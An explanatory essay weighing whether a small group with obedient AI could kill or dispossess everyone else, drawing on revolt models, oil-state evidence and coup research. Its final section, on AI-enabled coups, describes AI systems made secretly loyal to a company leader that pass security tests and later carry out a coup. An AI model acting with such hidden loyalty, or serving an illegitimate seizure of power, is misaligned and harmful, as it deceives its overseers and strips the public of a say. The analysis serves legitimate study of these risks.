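# Could a small group with powerful AI kill or dispossess everyone else, and what would stop it?

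## The question and the argument behind it

AI-enabled concentration of power is the prospect that advanced AI lets a very small number of people decide what happens to everyone else. Researchers often discuss it alongside the danger that AI systems escape human control and pursue their own aims. In a concentration of power, however, the AI may do exactly what its owners tell it, and the danger lies in what they want. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case as one in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. In a darker version, AI can do all useful work, including policing and fighting, so the people who control it need nobody else and could kill the rest of humanity or take its property.

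The worry starts from the fact that large undertakings have always needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Whoever leads such an effort has to persuade the staff that the work is good, or at least tolerable, but wouldn't have to persuade a workforce of AI systems.

### Terms

AI-enabled abundance means a state in which AI and robots produce far more than today with little or no human labour. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, claims in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that such machines will bring "amazing abundance" for all. The definition used here is similar, but it covers only how much the machines produce, not who receives it.

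Obedient AI means AI that reliably does what the people controlling it intend, whether that is building a hospital or clearing a village. Assuming obedience rules out an AI rebellion, but it also removes a safeguard. As 80,000 Hours points out, people tempted to seize power may hold back if they fear that their AI will turn on them, and with obedient AI they have no such fear. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders would not count as obedient in this sense. Building one would avoid the danger the argument describes only if the controlling group could not later retrain or replace it.

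The controlling group is the few people whose orders the most capable AI systems follow. They might be officials, company executives or a mixture. 80,000 Hours describes a mixed group in a fictional scenario set from 2029 to 2035, in which the US government consolidates AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. The executives' own AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and their security protocols filter what other members see. By the end, the executives could seize the council outright but don't need to. Several controlling groups could also exist at once, which would greatly affect how much any of them could do without being stopped.

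### Four outcomes

Nobody dies in that scenario, and the US economy triples. It is a long way from mass killing, yet discussions of AI and power tend to run the two together, along with two outcomes that lie between them:

- Killing: the group sets out to kill most or all other people.
- Violent dispossession: the group takes people's property, income or means of living by force or threat, and leaves them alive.
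- Neglect that ends in death: nobody aims at anyone's death, but people lose their livelihoods, the group does not support them, and they starve or sicken.
- Loss of political power with material comfort: people live well, perhaps far better than today, and have no say in anything that matters.

Dispossession in the broad sense covers any taking of people's property or livelihood against their will, whether or not the taker also kills them.

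*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a way to classify the two deadly outcomes. It sorts the ways AI could bring about "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, into five classes. The first is unintended omnicide, where no one intended to kill. The other four depend on who held the intent to kill: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself. A case that fits several classes goes into the earliest. An intention to kill only some people makes the whole event intentional, even if everyone else dies as collateral damage. This rule comes from the legal doctrine of transferred intent. If AI is obedient, the class of killing by AI itself is empty, but the other four remain possible.

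In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended omnicide, people die through neglect. Robots take over nearly all work and become the main producers and consumers. Landholders in one region after another find that farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, a few humans who protest violently are overpowered, and most of the rest starve. The robots in the story have legal personhood and wages, which obedient machines would not have. But if the group controlling obedient machines were buying the land instead, people without income still could not outbid it.

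Neglect could kill on a world scale only if most people had first lost the means to feed themselves, through sale, debt, pollution or force. People who kept their land, water and tools could go on farming and trading with one another much as they do now, however rich the controlling group became. If people lost these things by force, the neglect would have begun with violent dispossession.

Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story for each kind of human intent:

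- States: cheap robots and solar power make countries self-sufficient, so trade no longer restrains them. Leaders write "red lines" directly into fleets of military drones, and automated retaliation escalates into a war that kills almost everyone.
- Institutions: robotics companies learn to mine and manufacture without outside help, and fall into armed conflict with their own governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen while holding the only vaccine, hoping to bargain for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails.
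- Individuals: small groups who want humanity gone rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds until it works. Their motives range from punishing humanity for past evils to the thrill of dominance.

None of these stories has a secure group killing people because it has no use for them and wants what they have. The states and companies kill during a conflict they fear losing, and the individuals kill because killing is their aim. Self-sufficiency appears in the first two only as a background condition that makes the losses of war bearable. The taxonomy would still cover a cold-blooded killing for gain, since its classes are exhaustive, and the class would depend on who held the intent. But that isn't evidence that such a killing is likely, and the two authors assign no probabilities to any class.

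### The argument in five premises

The argument that a controlling group would take everything runs as follows:

1. AI ends the group's dependence on other people. It no longer needs their labour, taxes, military service or consent.
2. The group can take control with few human helpers.
3. The group has reason to take everything, where a large share might have satisfied it.
4. Neither deterrence (making the expected cost of an act exceed its expected gain) nor a coalition of opponents stops it.
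5. Neither norms nor commitments made earlier hold once breaking them pays.

Needing people in order to live well (premise 1) is different from needing them in order to win (premise 2). A ruler who lives off automated industry might still have needed a human army to capture it. A small group might seize a government with AI and still need farmers and nurses afterward.

Premises 1 and 2 describe only what the group is able to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures might lead to catastrophe, says, "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment." It argues that anyone who claims otherwise has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Premise 3 tries to explain the harm, and premises 4 and 5 cover why correction fails. The paper therefore shows that evidence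 of growing inequality in AI capability supports only premises 1 and 2. Because it is conceptual and estimates nothing, it cannot show that the gap between ability and outcome is wide.

The four outcomes draw on the premises very unevenly.

| Premise | Killing | Violent dispossession | Neglect ending in death | Comfort without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence ends | Needed in full, since the dead do no work | Needed in part: rulers can rob people whose labour they still use | Needed | Needed for the most part |
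| 2. Few helpers | Needed, unless many people would join in | Needed, unless many people would join in | Not needed: markets can shift control without a seizure | Not needed if control drifts slowly |
| 3. Reason to take everything | Needed, along with a reason to kill | Needed if the taking is total | Not needed: indifference is enough | Must be false, or the comfort ends |
| 4. No deterrence or opposing coalition | Needed, even against people with nothing to lose | Needed | Needed in part: nobody else steps in with food | Needed in part: opponents fail to win back a say |
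| 5. Norms and commitments fail | Needed, including the norm against mass killing | Needed for rules of property | Needed for duties of relief | Needed for political rules, while promises of support hold |

Mass death through neglect requires neither a seizure of power nor any wish to harm, which makes it seem the easiest kind to bring about, but it happens only if every group that could help does nothing or blocks the help. Deliberate killing takes only one group with the means, if nobody is able to stop it. Suppose ten groups share control of an abundant economy, and nine of them do not care whether anyone else eats. The tenth can still feed everyone, provided that it is rich enough and the others let it.

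Comfort without power is the mildest of the four, but it is insecure. 80,000 Hours says people would be materially well off "if the powerful chose to allow it". If the powerful chose differently a generation later, people could not strike, vote or fight their way back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, even when people survive and prosper, if humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way of regaining it. Heavy reliance on AI does not meet that test if people can still replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

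### Why killing takes a further argument

None of the five premises mentions killing. If all five are true, the group takes everything, and whether it then kills anyone is still undecided. The relation can be put in terms of probability. Let *D* be dispossession in the broad sense, with or without killing, and let *K* be the killing of the people dispossessed. The dead keep nothing, so every case of *K* is also a case of *D*, and

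P(*K*) = P(*D*) × P(*K* | *D*).

The last term is the chance that a group which takes everything also kills. For illustration, if *D* were 10 per cent and one such group in five would go on to kill, *K* would be 2 per cent. Killing can never be more probable than dispossession, and the two are equally probable only if dispossession always ends in killing.

The last term would be large if living people might revolt, if they occupied land or used water that the group wanted for something else, or if the group hated them. The risk of revolt is the most familiar of these reasons, and it weakens as the group grows more secure. 80,000 Hours observes that autocrats repress partly to stay in power, so rulers guaranteed to keep power forever would have no rational incentive to torture dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain. But it adds in the same profile that secure rulers face no repercussions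 when other people's interests become inconvenient. Both points can be right, because security removes both the fear that motivates killing and the repercussions that deter killing for convenience. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the survivors would get in the group's way. If they would do so very little, the most dangerous time may be the transition, when a group, like the company with the vaccine, already has the means to kill on a vast scale but still has enemies who could defeat it.

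Killing everyone is harder still. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate case from collapse or disaster, because people live in widely scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. A catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors. This is a strong reason to doubt that an accident would cause extinction. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a deliberate campaign would, since obedient machines could come back for the survivors. But a group that wanted only resources and safety would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors, so extinction for gain is less plausible than mass killing for gain.

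### How far AI stood from these conditions in late 2026

In 2026, AI was doing a large and growing share of research and coding under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At its rival Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September, according to a stock-market filing reported in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluation group METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI's contribution,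 with human researchers still in control. Outsiders cannot fully check that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI was also not reliably obedient in 2026. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents that year involving autonomous agents.

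Automation of physical work lagged much further behind. More than 60 per cent of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Counterpoint research figures reported by Hindustan Times. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where humanoid robots needed 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15. The article puts harder car-making jobs, such as welding and wiring, at least eight years away. One robotics founder told Hindustan Times that robots would be able to assemble others like themselves in less than two years, but he has a company to promote. In late 2026 a controlling group would still have depended on other people for food, power, chips and repairs, in large part because of the limits of robotics, so premise 1 was false.

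## Why rulers have needed the people they rule

A group that needs other people for its food, power and repairs has to keep those people alive and at least partly willing. Dependence is the need of those in power for other people's labour, taxes, military service or consent. In each case people have something to withhold:

- Labour: farmers, builders and clerks produce what the rulers live on. They can strike, work slowly or leave.
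- Taxes: governments take a share of what people earn. People can hide their income, and a government that ruins them collects less.
- Military service: soldiers and police enforce the rulers' orders. They can desert, change sides or refuse to fire.
- Consent: a government can't put a guard beside every citizen, so most people have to obey it without one. They can vote it out, ignore it or revolt.

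*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives two reasons why states and companies care about ordinary people. People bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power. Governments have a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts because educated and healthy people produce more that can be taxed. Fear of losing power also gives rulers a reason to grant people things that bring in no money.

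Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Slaveholders needed labour and took it by force. According to the historian Ian Morris, almost all farming societies became strict hierarchies, even though peasants grew the food. Rulers' need for labour protects workers' lives more than anything else, because the dead can't work. To win freedom or a decent share of the wealth as well, people have to be able to hurt their rulers, which usually takes organisation or weapons. In *The Intelligence Curse*, which draws on Morris's work, Drago and Laine give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Once smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell.

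Dependence also protects only the people rulers need. If AI ran the farms and factories while armies stayed human, soldiers would keep their leverage, and everyone else would depend on them to use it on their behalf. Many soldiers would, because their parents and neighbours would be among the people at risk. But a ruler who expected this could recruit from a loyal minority or hire foreigners.

### How AI could end the need for people

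Drago and Laine compare AI with oil, whereas most economists compare it with earlier tools. A plough or a computer makes workers more productive, so employers have more reason to hire them. Oil makes money for whoever controls the wells. Such income, which comes from owning something scarce and needs little labour from the population, is called a resource rent, and a country whose government depends on it is a rentier state. Andrew Ng describes the basic arrangement in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. The ruler hires foreign contractors to extract the oil, sells it, and pays security forces with the proceeds, so he has little reason to educate most of the population or respect their rights.

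Drago and Laine argue that AI that can replace human labour would put every powerful organisation in that ruler's position and would affect all four kinds of dependence.

People first lose the power they have as workers. Companies stop hiring when AI does the work more cheaply, and people whom nobody wants to employ gain nothing by striking. Tax revenue then shifts from wages to the companies that own or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine propose that when rich countries' accounts start to look like those of resource exporters, this indicates that the curse has taken hold.

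The last things rulers need from their people are soldiers and consent. Cheap autonomous drones could do the fighting, and AI surveillance could spot nearly every serious threat to a government before it grew. No oil state has become this independent of its people. Its ruler still employs people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and he has some reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A ruler who relied on AI would not have that reason, because AI will not run out.

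A broader argument, called gradual disempowerment, leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seeks power. On this view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. As AI systems become more competitive than people in one function after another, including work, decision-making, art and even companionship, institutions would lose their reason to serve people. No single improvement in AI would cause this change, and nobody would intend it.

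The two arguments differ most over who is left in charge. Drago and Laine expect the states and companies that collect the wealth to stay under human control, at least for a while, and everyone else to lose out. In gradual disempowerment, the owners may lose too. A company's directors might hand decisions to AI because their competitors had done so, and find years later that they could no longer follow or reverse what the company did. Gradual disempowerment also covers culture as well as the economy and the state, whereas *The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about money and force. If AI is obedient, Drago and Laine's argument fits better, since somebody's intentions still decide what happens. But the broader argument adds another way a group could gain control. Rulers' dependence on the people they rule could fade without anyone planning it, and whoever owned the machines could then ignore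 everyone else.

Companies need customers as well as workers, but people who earn nothing have no money to spend, so they have no leverage as customers. Ng gives the example of Tesla, which wants to sell as many cars as it can but sells them only to people who can afford one. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on an online forum, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the automated industry and could trade with one another, leaving the rest of the world to fend for itself. The same problem affects jobs that people would prefer a human to do. Most parents would rather have a human teacher for their children, as Drago and Laine accept, but somebody still has to find it worthwhile to fund the school.

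A commenter on the forum essay raised a more serious difficulty, which is that the owners of capital also depend on other people. Nearly everything they own is a legal title, which has value only because police and courts enforce it. A democratic state with an obedient AI army could tax the owners by force and pay everyone an income. The commenter also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60 per cent of national income rather than none. The essay's author replied that institutions might last for a time through inertia after people stopped needing each other, while those in charge gradually learned what they could get away with.

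Drago and Laine add that competition between countries would push the same way, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that did not. This pressure would be strong in an arms race but weak for a country that was already secure. No country has ever had a population with no economic value, so nobody can say from experience how long such a country's institutions would last. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers the breakdown of democratic institutions under concentrated AI wealth unlikely, but with grave consequences if it happened. He thinks AI could also bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

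### How much rulers must share to prevent a revolt

People who supply nothing their rulers need might still be able to revolt, and rulers might make concessions to prevent it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models this bargain to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them.

The model has a rich elite and a poor majority. Everyone owns some capital, which covers land, skills and machines. In each period, both sides first learn how favourable conditions are for a revolt. The elite then sets taxes, whose proceeds everyone shares equally, or gives the poor the vote. Finally the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, and the elite loses everything, but the fighting destroys part of the capital. If output is *Y*, a fraction *μ* of the economy survives, and the poor are a fraction *λ* of a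 population counted as 1, then each poor person gets

*μY* / *λ*

in every later period. The poor revolt if this is worth more to them than their own earnings plus what they expect the elite to give them.

In quiet periods *μ* is zero, so a revolt would win nothing and the elite shares nothing. In turbulent periods the elite may be able to buy peace with a tax that is "just high enough to prevent a revolution". But if the poor expect the payments to stop once calm returns, even the highest workable tax may not satisfy them. If it doesn't, the elite extends the vote to them so that redistribution will continue. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to the paper, so its exact thresholds need some caution.

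Suppose that an economy produces 100 and that ordinary people have no income of their own. Suppose too that their revolts can fail, unlike those in the model. A revolt succeeds with probability 0.4, destroys half of output, and leaves the rebels with nothing if it fails. Revolting is then worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 to them, and elites must share at least 20 to keep the peace. In general,

minimum to share = *p* × *s* × *Y*,

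where *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds, *s* is the fraction of output that survives it, and *Y* is output. Automated policing lowers *p*, and AI-enabled abundance raises *Y*.

| Situation | Output | Chance of success | Fraction surviving | Minimum to share | Minimum as part of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human police | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 20% |
| Automated police | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
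| Automated police, output up a hundredfold | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5% |
| The same, but rebels can use little of what they capture | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01% |

In the third row people have lost nearly all their leverage and still get two and a half times as much as they did at the start, because output rose a hundredfold while the chance of a successful revolt fell only fortyfold. Abundance makes up for lost leverage only if output grows by a larger factor than that chance falls. If better policing let just one revolt in 250 succeed, people would get 20 units again. If it let one in 10,000 succeed, they would get half a unit of the 10,000 produced.

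There is little reason to expect the two changes to keep pace. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for long, would take about 18 years to expand a hundredfold. A government might automate its police well before then. If it had done so after five years of this growth, output would be about 370 and the minimum would be less than 2. If people needed 10 to stay alive, an indifferent elite could let them starve and still expect to survive the revolt.

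The fourth row of the table allows for another change AI could bring. Peasants who seize an estate can farm it, but rebels who seize a data centre full of obedient AI may find that it still obeys only its owners, or that the owners have wiped it. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that some assets, such as human skills, are hard to expropriate. Machines that obey only their owners would be another example, and they would make revolt less attractive even when it had a fair chance of success. Punishment would also make revolt less attractive. In the third row, a penalty for failure that the rebels valued at 51 would outweigh an expected gain of 50, and the elite would not have to share anything.

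In the model, mass unemployment would at first increase what the elite must pay to keep people peaceful, because whatever people earn for themselves reduces the amount the elite has to provide. If the people in the first row earned 15 from their own work, the elite could satisfy them with another 5. If AI destroyed their jobs while the police were still human, the elite would have to provide the full 20. That amount would fall only when AI took over the policing too. People who wanted lasting guarantees from an elite would therefore do best to demand them after AI had taken their jobs but before it had taken over the policing.

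Scholars disagree about how well the fear of revolt explains past reforms. The timing in Britain fits. Parliament widened the electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8.12 per cent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient of incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). But other explanations fit the dates as well. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves think that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class all probably contributed. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, agree that the threat of violence helped but question whether it would have been enough, and they build a model in which the elite extends the vote without being forced to.

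In the preprint *Crisis without Collapse*, the independent researcher Ova (2026) goes further than Acemoglu and Robinson and describes elites as redistributing exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires. Ova's own figures make that hard to believe. In 2019 the Gini coefficient of incomes before taxes and benefits was almost the same in the United States (0.505), the United Kingdom (0.508) and Finland (0.512). After taxes and benefits it was 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 respectively. If fear of revolt alone explained the difference, rich Finns would have to fear it much more than rich Americans do. Elections, trade unions and beliefs about fairness are more likely causes. Unions would lose their strength as AI reduced the demand for labour, but beliefs about fairness would not necessarily weaken.

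### Evidence from oil states

Oil offers the closest thing to a test of whether rulers need their people, because it lets some governments fund themselves without relying on their people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 observations, each covering one country in one year. Ross scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. He estimated how well that reliance predicted the score five years later, after allowing for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and the year.

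Each percentage point of reliance on fuel went with a score about 0.035 points lower. At 45 per cent, roughly Nigeria's level in 1991, that comes to about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. Metals and ores had a slightly stronger association, and other commodities had none. Ross had reason to expect this contrast, because farming needs more workers for the same value of exports and its income usually goes to private owners, whereas the state collects most of the income from minerals. The pattern is roughly what one would see if governments treated people better when they needed them.

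Ross describes several ways oil could have this effect. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say in its spending. It can buy support, crowd out independent organisations and pay for larger security forces. Oil wealth may also fail to produce the education and specialised jobs that help people organise. The link with taxation is contested. Ross cites the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

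Ross reports a weakness in his main result in a footnote. Oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country with itself over time. Oil states may be less democratic for reasons that predate the oil. His measure, fuel exports relative to GDP, is also a problem because it rises when bad government stunts the rest of the economy. Measuring democracy five years later only partly solves this problem.

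Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over the long run and found that reliance on oil and minerals had not promoted dictatorship, and might even have favoured democracy. Andersen and Ross responded directly in *The Big Oil Change* (2012), but other researchers have since reached conclusions closer to Haber and Menaldo's. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several methods for following countries over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy scores, civil liberties or political rights.

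So oil states tend to be less free, but it is much less certain that oil made them so. This counts against the stronger versions of the dependence argument. If rulers turned on their people as soon as they had another source of income, the change should be easy to see within countries after they struck oil.

A democracy score also doesn't measure how well people live, and an autocrat may refuse them a vote but still keep them healthy. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource rents, a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The money there had gone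 to the president's circle and the forces he needed to keep it, while most people still lived in abject poverty and the state had barely developed outside the security services.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. In Oman and most other Gulf monarchies, elites who feared a revolt built welfare states to prevent one. In the terms of the worked example, the Sultan of Oman faced a higher *p*. The revolt model predicts this pattern, but a single pair of countries can't confirm the model, because the two rulers may also have differed in character. Since Oman's welfare state depended on the threat of revolt, Drago and Laine take little comfort from it. They argue that a regime that gives way under threat can return to repression later, and that surveillance and drones could remove the threat altogether.

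### Norway against Nigeria and Congo

People who expect AI wealth to be shared often cite Norway. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and the country ranks second on the UN's Human Development Index. It remained a democracy as the oil money came in. They think that even if oil income grew to 95 per cent of GDP, Norway would still share enough to make its poorest tenth better off than most people in rich countries are today.

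Pessimists answer that Nigeria and Congo are more typical. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, while an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weaker than it seems, because most of those minerals are untapped and produce no income, and the country has been through ruinous wars. Oil states with steady revenue and a secure government, such as Equatorial Guinea, are better evidence for the pessimists' view.

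The optimists can also reply that neither Nigeria nor Congo was a rich democracy when its resource income arrived, while the countries where the leading American AI companies operate already are. Norway may be the right comparison for countries that start out rich and democratic, and the record for such countries is perfect. Other evidence gives this some support. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. They also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that before Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press. Holden offers this as a reason for other countries to be careful about copying Norway, but it is also a reason to think that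 institutions built in advance can survive the arrival of resource income.

The perfect record, however, comes from one country, and its rents were far smaller than the hypothetical requires. On Ross's figures, fuel exports were 13.5 per cent of Norway's GDP in the mid-1990s. Even Brunei, at the top of his list, reached only 48 per cent, so no country has come near 95. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so most of its money still comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work. Norway shows that a good democracy can receive a large windfall without turning on its citizens while it still needs them, but we can't tell from its history how it would behave if it did not need them.

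However they treated their people, all oil states, including Nigeria and Equatorial Guinea, have needed some of them to serve in their armed forces. Ross cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who observed that Iran spent much of its oil wealth before 1979 on the military. In the revolution that year, the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government fell, whereas an army of obedient machines would have kept fighting for him.

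## Whose help a seizure of power needs

In 1979 the Iranian army stayed neutral, which allowed a revolution to bring down the government. Soldiers matter just as much when the attack comes from inside the state. Anyone trying to seize a country has needed people to make arrests, guard ministries and, if necessary, shoot, and the attempt failed if too many of them stood aside. Premise 2 of the argument is that a group with obedient AI could seize power with hardly any such people.

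### Why coups depend on what soldiers expect of one another

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why some coups succeed and others fail. Singh compiled a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana. He defines a coup attempt as an open move by some part of the military, police or security forces to overthrow the government. He counts it as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over (both definitions quoted in Anderson, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, 2016).

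Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed in a coup. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and for the soldiers under them. Singh rejected the older account that a coup is like an election among officers, who back whichever side they agree with. He also rejected the account that it is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes both accounts.

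Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Good information is scarce during a coup, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*. If it succeeds, he is better off by *G* for having joined. If it fails, he is worse off by *L* for having joined. Joining pays when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means when

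*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If failure means a firing squad, *L* might be 9 and *G* only 3, and the officer joins only if he puts the chance of success above 75 per cent. His opinion of the government doesn't appear in the formula. If every officer thinks the chance is 50 per cent, they all stay in barracks and the coup fails. If something convinces them that the chance is 80 per cent, they all join and the coup succeeds, even though their political views haven't changed.

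Plotters therefore have an obvious reason to capture the main radio station early. Singh argues that they should use it to announce that they have already won and that the army is with them, instead of justifying their cause. He also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, because generals have the connections to make victory look certain.

In August 1991, the plotters who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread reports, many of them false, that soldiers and officers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup failed without the troops having to refuse the order.

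Orbach accepts much of this but thinks that Singh leaves out conviction. His main examples come from before 1950, where Singh's data begin:

- Japan, February 1936: junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. There were signs at first that undecided officers might join them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the revolt put down. The rebels' senior allies dropped them and their soldiers deserted.
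- Germany, July 1944: the conspirators and their opponents both assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals against a living Hitler. Once the radio announced that he had survived the bomb, the conspirators went on claiming the army's support, but it was no longer credible.

The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a more recent difficulty for Singh's argument. The rebels seized a major television station and announced on air that they had won, much as he would have recommended, but the coup failed. President Erdogan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

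Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach wonders whether the conclusions reflect conditions there. Anderson similarly thinks that a country where bloodless coups are normal needs a different analysis from one where a coup is an utter break with legitimacy. In Singh's data, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent in Latin America had at least one coup attempt. An officer in a country that has never had a coup has much better reason to expect his colleagues to stay loyal.

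The two accounts are more compatible than either suggests. Beliefs about the emperor or Hitler mattered partly because each officer knew that the others held them, so these beliefs changed *q* for everyone. Dean's *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, quotes David Hume's remark that political leaders have only opinion to support them. On Singh's account, the most important opinion is each soldier's opinion of what the other soldiers will do.

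This is worse news for premise 2 than it may seem. If soldiers refuse mainly because they doubt that a coup will work, a plotter doesn't have to replace all of them with machines. In the example above, officers join once they put the chance of success above 75 per cent, so a machine force with an 80 per cent chance of winning on its own would bring the human army over to its side. The Soviet plotters might have gone ahead in 1991 if they had commanded even a modest force that was certain to obey. Soldiers who refuse out of conviction would be harder to win over, but they would have to refuse even though they expected to lose.

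### Three ways AI could replace helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a group might seize power without other people's help. The three researchers wrote it for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They define an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human helpers. This definition is broader than Singh's, which would exclude a company that seized power with robots and no soldiers. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

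One risk factor is AI that is loyal only to the head of an institution. An army of autonomous weapons could take its orders from one person. Commanders would probably be cautious about deploying such weapons, but competition with other countries might push them to move faster, and a powerful head of state could press for systems that put his commands above the law. He could also start with the civil service, where loyal AI could watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda until he no longer had to respect the constitution. If people then went on strike, AI could do their jobs. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him, which gives them a reason to hesitate.

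Another is secret loyalty. AI may appear to serve the law or its owner while secretly working for someone else. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Davidson and colleagues worry most about leaders inside AI projects. A chief executive who had already replaced his staff with loyal AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors without anyone else knowing. In the terms used here, such AI is perfectly obedient, but to someone other than its buyers. Secret loyalty would also deprive everyone else of warning, so officers couldn't begin to guess which side would win until they knew that someone was trying to seize power.

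The remaining factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A few officials or executives might have access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gather power until they could stage a coup. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Companies run their most advanced systems internally first, and some people there have privileged access. If a company uses these systems to automate its own research, its lead may grow, and it has less reason to release them. Stix and colleagues fear that power could build up this way without anyone outside noticing. They acknowledge that little is publicly known about what companies do with their internal systems, so they argue more from incentives than from observed behaviour.

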